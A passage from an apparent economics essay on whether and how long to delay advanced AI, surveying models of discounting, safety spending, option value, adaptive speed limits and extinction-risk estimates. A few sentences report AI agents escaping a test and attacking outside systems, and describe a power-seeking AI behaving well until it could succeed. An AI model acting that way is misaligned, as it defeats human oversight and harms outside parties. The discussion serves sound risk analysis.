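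Bostrom argued in 2003 that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If people now alive could never benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He called that a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. But if there were even a 1 percent chance that some of them could live long enough to benefit, they would have a strong interest in space being settled before they died. He concluded that someone with this view should emphasise speed and weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of extinction. His 2026 paper works out that comparison, so its support for short delays does not contradict his 2003 paper.

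Even on the impersonal view, the best delay is not endless, because other dangers could destroy humanity while it waits. In Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, let h be the yearly chance that something else wipes out humanity. If a successful launch ends all such dangers, the chance of reaching a good future by launching at time t is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting raises the second factor and lowers the first. It is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, grows by a larger percentage each year than h. When the risk p itself falls at a constant rate k, humanity should launch once

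p ≤ h/(h + k).

This is the stopping rule for existing people whose lives after AI would be infinitely good, except that humanity's background extinction rate replaces the individual death rate. The next table shows the effect of that change when k is 0.1 and the starting risk is 50 percent. The extinction rates in the table are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Danger while waiting | Yearly rate | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from a 50% risk |
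|---|---|---|---|
| Individual death, Bostrom's 2026 model | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Individual death, actual current rate | 0.8% | 7.4% | 19 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait two to seven times as long to launch AI as someone who cares only about people now alive. If that longer wait lasted 39 years, about 2.4 billion people would die during it at the current death rate, though perhaps half of them would have died anyway if humanity had launched AI immediately with a 50 percent risk of extinction.

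The result also implies that humanity should launch eventually if the background hazard h never falls, because the chance of surviving without superintelligence then approaches zero over time. Even a very risky launch is better than never launching. This argument fails if people could reduce the other dangers themselves, or if superintelligence would not end those dangers.

### What if the danger never ends?

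The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that surviving one great danger would secure an immensely long future. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who believe humanity faces high existential risk should usually put a lower value on reducing it, because something else would probably destroy humanity later.

A simple model shows why. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century, including this one. The expected value of the future is then

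v × (1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries. Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The value of the future rises by

f × v.

Even removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) adds only one century of value, whether that risk was 20 percent or 1 percent, although the first reduction is twenty times as large. So lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 years of welfare if the continuing risk is 1 percent a century, but only five years if it is 20 percent.

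A continuing risk of extinction works much like a discount rate, because it makes humanity less likely to survive to each later century. In an outline of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad says one consequence of his argument is that there is less need for controversial forms of discounting. Someone who rejects pure time preference may still give the distant future little weight because humanity will probably be extinct by then.

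We can compare all these reasons for discounting by asking how long a delay is worth accepting to lower extinction risk by one percentage point. If nearly all the value comes after AI and the starting risk is small, the longest worthwhile delay is roughly 0.01/h years, where h is the yearly rate at which later benefits lose value.

| Why later benefits count for less | Yearly rate h | Delay worth one percentage point |
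|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference of 2% | 2% | 6 months |
| People now alive die at the current rate | 0.8% | 15 months |
| Extinction risk of 20% a century, forever | about 0.2% | 5 years |
| Pure time preference of 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 years |
| Extinction risk of 1% a century, forever | about 0.01% | 100 years |
| Extinction risk of one in ten million a century, forever | one in a billion | 10 million years |

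Bostrom writes in *Astronomical Waste* that the loss from delayed settlement would still be enormous with some discounting. That may be true, but even very little discounting changes how long a delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in extinction risk. His figure of ten million years holds only with almost no time preference and a future so safe that humanity could expect to survive for about a billion years.

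Thorstad considers the best reply to be the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If risk fell to 0.1 percent per century from the next century on, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth 1,000 years. He doubts that the evidence supports the hypothesis. Its defenders can argue that AI would bring about this fall, because a well-designed superintelligence could help prevent wars, pandemics and other disasters. But the case for a very long delay then depends on optimism about AI's eventual effects as well as fear of its earlier dangers. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth could shorten such a dangerous period.

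Another reply is that later centuries may be worth more than this one. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper describes a race between the growing value of the future and the accumulating risk. If each century is worth 25 percent more than the last, growth exactly offsets a 20 percent risk per century, and the total value has no limit. When γ is above 1, however, wellbeing per person has an upper limit, so this growth would have to come mainly from a larger population. The same assumption raised Jones's cut-off to 91 percent. Because only AI makes the population grow in Jones's model, the assumption justified taking a huge risk to get AI there, whereas here it justifies going to great lengths to avoid extinction.

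### Does the case for caution need future people?

People alive today have a strong interest in not being killed, so concern about extinction doesn't depend on longtermism, though many people associate the two. Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral priorities. Jones cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk without giving any weight to future generations.

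There are about 340 million Americans, so lowering extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives on average. At $10 million a life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or about 12 percent of a year's US output. Benefits to other countries would add to this total.

Jones builds this argument into a model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the value a typical American places on avoiding a 1 percent risk of death, which is $100,000. He then draws an analogy to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of output by limiting their activities. He admits that the analogy has many limits and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

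In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years, and then face a single extinction risk. If they spend the best possible share of income, s, on safety, it satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption).

Here δ is the extinction risk, and η is the percentage by which it falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 years for the value of remaining life. Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent, so people should spend almost 2 percent of income on safety.

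His full calculation gives a much larger answer. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. If the risk is only 0.5 percent, or if a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million, the share falls to 8.3 percent. When he draws the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, the best share averages more than 8 percent. Spending nothing is best in some cases, mainly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

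None of these figures includes future generations. Jones can add their welfare to the value of remaining life, and even modest concern for them substantially raises the best level of spending. In the baseline, people should spend 15.8 percent of output for a decade for their own safety alone, even though his formulas imply that this would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He chose the effectiveness of spending for illustration, so the exact share means little until someone measures how much spending reduces the risk.

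The argument also supports safety spending more strongly than it supports delay. Existing people would pay for safety research out of their income, but a delay would also shorten their lives if AI would have cured their diseases. Jones's spending model takes AI development as given and covers only how to make it safer, so it does not compare spending with delay.

His two models allow a rough comparison when γ is 2. Giving up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years lowers wellbeing by about as much as losing 1.9 years of today's consumption. In his one-off model, delaying a perfectly safe AI by a year lowers wellbeing by about as much as losing 0.7 years of consumption if the AI would only raise growth to 10 percent, and about three years if it would also halve mortality. A one-year delay therefore does less harm than the spending programme if AI brings only growth, but more if it also brings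 major medical advances. People who expect the greatest medical benefits have the most reason to look for safety improvements that can be funded without a delay.

However, more funding can't fully substitute for time. It can pay for researchers and compute, but some experiments take time no matter how well funded they are.

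## What does irreversibility add to the case for waiting?

Safety research can justify a delay by lowering the risk. A delay can also be worthwhile if the risk stays the same but people find out whether the danger is real. They lose some time if AI turns out to be safe, but if it turns out to be deadly, they can still decide not to launch it, which is no longer possible after a launch.

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when people may learn something before they have to make it. The idea comes from two 1974 papers on irreversible environmental damage, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) summarise the result in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, writing that a society that expects to learn more should favour decisions that leave it flexible, even if it is indifferent to risk. The argument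 therefore does not require sharply curved utility, on which the results of Jones's models depended heavily.

### Launching now or next year

Suppose that AI is safe with probability 0.9, and that launching a safe AI gains 10. Launching a dangerous one loses 30, permanently. Anything that happens a year later counts for 0.95 as much. Launching now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.

This is above zero, so launching now is better than never launching. But suppose everyone will know by next year whether AI is safe. People who wait will then launch it only if it is, and waiting is worth

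0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55.

If they learned nothing during the year, they would face the same gamble later, worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. The quasi-option value is therefore 8.55 − 5.7 = 2.85. The year's delay lowers the gamble's value by 0.3, so waiting is better than launching now by 2.85 − 0.3 = 2.55.

A year of research probably won't fully settle whether AI is dangerous. Let d be the chance that a year of waiting exposes the danger if AI is dangerous, and suppose there are no false alarms. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × (6 + 3d), which is more than 6 if d is above about 10.5 percent. The table also shows the result for other starting risks, and how long it is best to wait in total if every further year has the same chance of exposing the danger.

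| Chance that a year exposes a real danger | Value of waiting one year | Launching now is better if risk is below | Best wait from a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.70 | 25% | none |
| 10% | 5.99 | 10.3% | none |
| 25% | 6.41 | 5.5% | 3 years |
| 50% | 7.13 | 3.1% | 2 years |
| 100% | 8.55 | 1.6% | 1 year |

The 25 percent in the first row is an ordinary risk cut-off. If waiting a year would settle the question, people should launch now only if the risk is below 1.6 percent. A cut-off like Jones's can therefore be much too high for deciding whether to launch today, even if all its inputs are right. But the argument doesn't justify waiting forever. Each year without an alarm lowers the estimated risk, and after a few years, waiting another year is no longer worthwhile.

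Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory gives up the option of building it later, when it will know more about demand. It should build now only if the expected profit also covers the value of that option. In the AI example, if waiting would settle the question, a successful launch would have to be worth almost 67 instead of 10 to justify launching at once. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) connects this option value with the case for precaution.

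The argument for waiting holds only if the bad outcome is hard to undo and the delay can be undone by launching later. In the example, if people could switch off a dangerous AI after losing only 3, launching now would be worth 8.7, slightly more than waiting a year for a certain answer. Launching now would also be better if there were more than a 30 percent chance that the opportunity would disappear during the year.

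For waiting to be worthwhile, people must also learn something that could change their decision, and false alarms make this harder. Suppose the evidence made 30 percent of safe systems look dangerous, and people permanently abandoned every system that looked dangerous. Waiting would not be worthwhile even if the evidence correctly identified every dangerous system.

Shorter delays require much less learning to be worthwhile. At the same yearly discount, a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of exposing a real danger. This threshold accounts only for the discount, not for deaths or rivals' actions during the delay.

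### Does expecting better science justify caution now?

In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein studied this question in general terms. According to Gollier and colleagues, he proved that expecting more information strengthens the incentive to stay flexible. He also found a test for whether people should do less of something today because they expect better evidence tomorrow.

Someone who expects better evidence expects their beliefs to change more, though they don't yet know in which direction. Under Epstein's test, people should do less now if these larger changes in belief reduce the average future value of doing slightly more today. This requires the marginal future value of today's action to be concave in the probabilities.

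The launch example passes the test. People cannot act on later evidence once they have launched AI irreversibly, so launching now is worth 6 however much they learn. If they wait, they can act on the evidence, which raises the value of waiting from 5.7 to as much as 8.55. Better information therefore always strengthens the case for delaying an all-or-nothing launch, whatever the curvature of utility.

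The answer is less clear if people choose how much of something to use and the harm builds up gradually. Gollier and colleagues consider a product that may be toxic. People consume it in two periods, and scientists report on its toxicity in between. Any damage comes in the second period, in proportion to that period's consumption plus whatever remains from the first. Suppose two societies face the same risk today, but one expects better science. The question is whether that society should consume less in the first period.

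Better science will let people match their later consumption to the real danger. This makes them better off on average, so they can worry less and consume more today. But their later choices will also depend more heavily on what the science finds, which makes their future more uncertain. This gives them a reason to cut back today in case the danger proves serious.

The second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly someone saves against an uncertain future. For the utility functions Jones uses, the condition is

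γ + 1 > 2γ,

which is true only when γ is below 1. With log utility the two effects cancel, and with γ = 2 the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more now. Gollier and colleagues find that the condition gives a definite answer for standard families of utility functions, for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of damage. Outside these cases, better information can push either way.

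Irreversibility adds a reason for caution. If people cannot remove accumulated poison, consuming less today lets them keep their total exposure lower later. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, the best science cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 when people could reverse their exposure, and to less than 2 when they could not. With γ = 2, the two motives opposed each other, and slightly better science sometimes raised consumption and sometimes lowered it.

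Sharply curved utility makes people less cautious in the model of Gollier and colleagues, but in Jones's models it made them accept much less extinction risk. The results are compatible because Jones studies how large a risk to accept, while Gollier and colleagues study how people should change today's behaviour when they expect to learn more. Their model also lets people make up for early exposure by consuming less later. That may fairly describe the gradual spread of AI through schools and offices, but using less AI later cannot make up for extinction.

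### Learning while the clock runs

Economic models of AI reach different conclusions about delay mainly because they make different assumptions about how society learns. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns by waiting. In its model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or AI, which improves faster. AI may cause a disaster, and the more capable it is by then, the greater the damage. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors using AI cannot switch back to the old technology.

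In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Every quiet year is good news. The estimated chance of disaster falls to about 13 percent after ten years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40. A sector should adopt AI once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it, which is

(chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (cost of being stuck).

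In the example, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Acemoglu and Lensman report that adoption should take about 40 years if AI grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Their formula also gives the earlier dates in the table. The last column shows the effect of making AI easier to abandon.

| Growth of AI technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted | All have adopted, if only a tenth cannot switch back |
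|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 | year 22 |
| 3.8% a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 | year 34 |

Irreversibility accounts for this caution. If every sector could switch back, each should adopt AI as soon as it was better than the old technology.

More surprisingly, faster-growing AI should take longer to spread. The first sectors adopt it earlier because it becomes useful sooner. But the potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay loses relatively little when future growth is rapid. This result holds only if the damage would exceed what AI produces in a sector; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

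Companies would adopt AI earlier than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the evidence improves.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits misuse and dependence better than extinction. In the model, a disaster damages only the sectors that have adopted AI, and society survives and can respond. Extinction would also kill the people in sectors that had not adopted it. They got their starting probability of 20 percent by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk to include lesser misuses, but the losses in their calculation are much smaller than extinction.

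Most importantly for delay, they assume that people would discover the danger equally fast whether every sector used AI or none did. They made this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might teach people more or raise the risk.

### Learning by use

Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) drops that assumption. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it. He compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm before anyone adopts the technology.

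The next table applies Gans's model to an AI that brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if harmful, does damage of 30 per period. The second period counts 0.95 times as much as the first. Each entry is the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period. In the last column, laboratory work is certain to expose any harm by the second period. Two formulas in Gans's draft contain algebra errors, so these figures come directly from the payoffs he describes.

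| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | all | all | all |
| 25% | all | all | 76% | none |
| 35% | none | all | 46% | none |
| 45% | none | all | none | none |

At 45 percent, an immediate launch loses 3.5 on average in the first period. But if people can reverse the launch, they will stop after a bad first period and continue after a good one, and the chance of a good second period is worth 5.2. Since this is more than the expected loss, they should adopt AI everywhere to find out whether it goes well.

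When adoption is irreversible, being able to learn about AI's harms by using it should make optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to adopt it. If the chance that AI is harmful is 25 percent, people who would otherwise adopt it everywhere should keep it out of a quarter of the economy. If the chance is 35 percent, people who would otherwise refuse AI should let almost half of the economy try it, even though that part could never give it up. If a laboratory could find the harm instead, both groups should wait for its results.

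These results favour adoption partly because the model has only two periods, so waiting one period gives up half the time in which AI could be useful. A one-year delay would give up a much smaller share of AI's benefits.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers can learn from a limited release, or beta test. In their model, society should release the AI to everyone at once if the expected harm is low. If the expected harm is high, society should release it to a small group and then decide whether to continue. The best group size depends on the future value of the information compared with the expected loss from each extra user today.

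Suppose that only a release to everyone would certainly reveal the harm, but a release to a quarter of the population would have a 50 percent chance of revealing it. Under their formula, the test should include 25 percent of people if the later benefit of the information equals today's loss per user, and 1 percent if the benefit is a fifth of that loss.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that regulators either approve an AI immediately or require a test, then use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw it. In their model, taxes on expected or actual damage work less well because developers are more optimistic than society about the harm, and the regulator cannot see what developers believe. As an example of a limited release, they cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks. They also quote Altman,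 who said that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks was "to ship product and learn".

His advice is much harder to defend if a release is irreversible. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversibility as a special case in which the second period has no weight. Nobody can then use the test results, so if the expected harm exceeds the benefit, the best number of testers is zero.

A small test must also put only a few people at risk. In their model, harm to society grows in proportion to the number of users. This is plausible for misleading advice or harm to students' learning, but an AI that escapes from a test can harm people who never used it, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face. A beta test of such a system could put everyone at risk, even with only a handful of users.

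### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People can learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in a model of a company that decides in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology. The company can stop or go further but can never go back. Going further reveals more about the technology but risks irreversible harm. Staying at the same level may also reveal something, but it postpones the benefits of going further.

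A regulator wants to influence the company but knows less than the company does and cannot tell how it learns. The company is also too willing to take risks, because it gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad. The regulator could tax the technology, subsidise restraint or forbid certain levels of the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives the highest expected welfare in the worst case the regulator considers possible.

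The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far she would take the technology if she ran it herself, using only the evidence she has, and makes that level the legal maximum. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. As evidence arrives, the regulator revises the next cap, which may rise quickly, slowly or not at all.

The regulator's worst case cannot be better than if she ran the technology herself, because the company might know nothing that she does not. The proof also shows that the cap never does worse than running it herself. If the company knows more, it may go more slowly than the cap allows. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hold back gives society an even stronger reason to want that restraint. The restraint therefore helps society on average, even if the regulator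 does not know the reason for it.

Other policies can offer the same best guarantee as the speed limit, but the regulator may later find that a different policy would be better. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only one of these policies that she will never have a reason to abandon. Companies therefore have less reason to behave strategically in the hope of changing the rules.

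The theorem shows what form the rule should take, but not how strict it should be. The speed limit could be anything from zero, which is a complete pause, to a limit so high that it never slows anyone down. To set the limit, the regulator needs to know how harmful the technology might be, how quickly evidence arrives and how much future benefits count. She must also be able to measure the level of the technology and stop the company from exceeding the limit. The model has only one company, so it cannot show what happens if a rival outside her control keeps going.

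Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the result would still hold if waiting also gave researchers time to make the technology safer. The regulator would account for this progress when choosing her own best path, and the cap would again follow that path.

### Which dangers would show themselves in time?

The launch example can be extended to compare learning by use with learning by waiting. Suppose a dangerous AI has a probability s of giving a survivable warning when people use it, so that they can switch it off after losing 3. Otherwise they lose the full 30. Launching now is then worth 6 + 2.7s. Let d again be the chance that a year of waiting exposes the danger, and suppose that use after a later launch would be just as likely to give a survivable warning of any danger the wait had missed. Waiting a year is then worth 0.95 × (6 + 2.7s + (3 − 2.7s) × d). Launching now is better if the cost of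 the year's delay exceeds the value of what people would learn from it:

0.05 × (6 + 2.7s) > 0.95 × (3 − 2.7s) × d.

For example, if waiting a year would reveal half of all dangerous systems, launching now is better only if use would give a survivable warning of more than about 79 percent of them. The threshold is high because people who wait can still benefit from such a warning when they launch later. The values of s and d probably differ greatly between dangers.

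Using AI gives people good warning of many ordinary harms. Weaker systems already help people commit fraud and spread false information, and society survives long enough to notice. Some of these harms may not appear in a laboratory because they depend on how large numbers of people respond. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which might make students less motivated at first but later give them better personal teaching. A short experiment could miss that benefit, just as it could miss the wider effects of a new social media algorithm. A general delay may teach people very little about such harms.

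However, people can't always reverse a harm once they notice it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. A limited trial in some schools would be better than a ban or immediate adoption everywhere.

Some dangers may not cause smaller accidents first that would serve as a warning. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) discusses harms that are "lumpy and extreme", such as an engineered pandemic. Each year without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, so it continues, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The paper shows that a steady tax on development can leave society with unlimited losses in the worst case, and that a hard limit prevents this. Laboratory tests may still help, because evaluators can check whether a model gives useful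 instructions for making a weapon before anyone builds one.

Loss of control over AI is harder to classify. The July breakout was a survivable warning that AI agents may escape a test and attack outside systems, but it gave much less evidence about whether a more capable system would try to take power from humans. A system with that aim would have reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed, so its good behaviour would give people almost no evidence about its aims.

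How much a clean record lowers the estimated risk therefore depends on how likely a dangerous system would have been to show problems by now. Starting from a 10 percent risk, a clean record lowers the estimate to 1.1 percent if nine in ten dangerous systems would have shown problems. If only one in ten would have, the estimate falls to 9.1 percent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The first reason is weaker than the second, since a dangerous decision can still turn out well. They published this version in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the breakout, so their judgment does not take it into account.

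Regulators can delay more capable AI models and still learn from use by letting people keep using existing ones, as most of the 2026 proposals for slower development would do. Researchers can then learn from millions of users and from tests of models whose abilities are no longer changing. This works only if lessons from existing models apply to the next ones. Because most of the risk in Gan's scenario comes in the last few months, a speed limit that responded only to visible harm would probably tighten too late.

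If neither ordinary use nor existing tests would reveal a danger, s and d are both close to zero, and so is the quasi-option value of waiting. Irreversibility alone then gives people no reason to delay a launch that they would make later anyway. They would have a reason to delay only if they expected safety research to lower the risk in the meantime, or to produce tests that could expose the danger before launch.

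## Is caution justified when nobody knows the probability?

The calculations so far have started from an assumed extinction risk. Published estimates run from less than 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent, and no experiment can show which is right. Anyone deciding whether to delay AI development therefore needs a way to choose without knowing p.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. According to the group's *FAQ*, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some are asked only about the next 100 years, and others only about outcomes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI.

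In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered the general version. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38 to 51 percent of respondents that year, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance.

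AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When the same researchers were asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a slower one, 34 percent a faster one and 29 percent the current one.

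Several well-known researchers gave estimates of the risk of extinction from AI in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's estimate applies only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

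Forecasters tend to give lower numbers. Growiec and Prettner list 0.38 percent for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They also report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* answered a question about a smaller disaster, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes an MIT study whose threshold for a disaster was much lower still.

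| Who estimated | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Any time | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Forecasting panel, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
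| Forecasting panel, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| MIT study, without more safeguards | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 5 years | 10% |

Several estimates are ten percent, but they refer to very different events. Extinction would kill thousands of times as many people as a disaster that kills a million, so Hubinger and the MIT experts disagree widely unless almost any large AI disaster would kill everyone.

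Repetition also makes the figure look better supported than it is. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was also 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. He thinks the models probably echo published estimates, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar authorities.

### Problems with using these numbers as p

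In Jones's models, p is the chance that everyone dies if society goes ahead with advanced AI. The survey answers cover disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of each answer refers to extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. The survey figures are therefore too high to use as p.

Most of the estimates also include the chance that advanced AI never arrives, which makes them too low. Growiec and Prettner write the overall probability as

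p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ the chance that they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them. To reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, they set p₁ at 20 percent and the other three at 10 percent. If such AI does arrive, the risk on those numbers is 1.9 percent, five times as high and equal to Jones's cut-off for γ = 3. The four inputs are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations, since nobody has asked the forecasters for theirs.

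Low estimates may also assume that governments will act. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania noted that some optimists probably expect a ban or strict regulation. Using their figures to argue that regulation is unnecessary would then be circular.

Critics have also questioned who answers the survey and how its wording affects them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 invitation because he thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15 percent of those invited took part that year, and 10 percent in the next round. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5 percent median as everyone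 else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond, but it may also mean that thinking about the subject does little to improve accuracy.

Karger and colleagues found a result in 2023 that is harder to explain. They gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than other respondents' estimates. If the 5 percent median fell by that much, it would be about 1 in 20 million, below even Growiec and Prettner's strictest limit. AI Impacts doubts that the effect would hold up, because researchers who meant a tiny number would more naturally have entered 0 or 1 percent than 5. It also notes that only one study has found the effect.

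### Why no record can settle the question

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have records of millions of drivers. No such records exist for human extinction caused by AI, because humanity has never gone extinct or built a machine that outperforms people at everything. Growiec and Prettner find no precedents or even close analogies. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

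Forecasters' track records do not help much either. People who forecast many elections can check how often their 10 percent forecasts come true, but nobody could check a forecast of extinction after the event. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have little reason to forecast extinction even if they expect it, because they could never collect the points for being right.

Complete ignorance does not imply any particular probability of extinction. If all four of Growiec and Prettner's probabilities are 50 percent, the risk is 19 percent, but someone equally ignorant who treats survival as a single coin flip gets 50 percent. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. AI extinction is an extreme case of uncertainty.

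The disagreement matters because the estimates fall on both sides of Jones's cut-offs, the highest risks at which going ahead with AI is better than never doing so. If AI only raises growth, the cut-offs run from about 2 to 35 percent, depending on the utility function. Hanania reports that in a December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1 percent or less, half answered 10 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. At 1 percent, going ahead is better under all three of Jones's utility functions. At 10 or 25 percent, it is better only under near-log utility. If successful AI also halved mortality, going ahead would be better under all three even at 25 percent, but only slightly.

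### Using the average

One response is to average the estimates and maximise expected welfare as usual. In a single choice between launching and never launching, the expected welfare from launching is (1 − p) × V, where p is the probability of extinction and V is welfare if humanity survives, so only the average of p matters. For example, a 50-50 chance that the risk is either 0 or 20 percent is as bad as a known risk of 10 percent.

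If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the right average is the survey's mean of 18.3 percent. The better-known median of 10 percent gives too little weight to the minority with very high estimates. With γ = 2, both figures are well above the cut-off of 4.9 percent that applies if AI only raises growth, and below the 29 percent that applies if it also lengthens lives. Choosing the mean over the median changes the answer for anyone whose cut-off is between 10 and 18 percent, which includes people with γ = 1.5 if AI would make consumption infinite.

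The method of averaging matters much more when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In Growiec and Prettner's list, the lowest named estimate is Yann LeCun's, at under 0.01 percent, and the highest is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, at over 95 percent. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 95 percent is about 47.5 percent, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 1 percent. If exactly one of the two men is right and each is equally likely to be, calculating expected welfare requires the ordinary average. But equal weights are hard to defend, and choosing any others requires a judgment about whom to believe.

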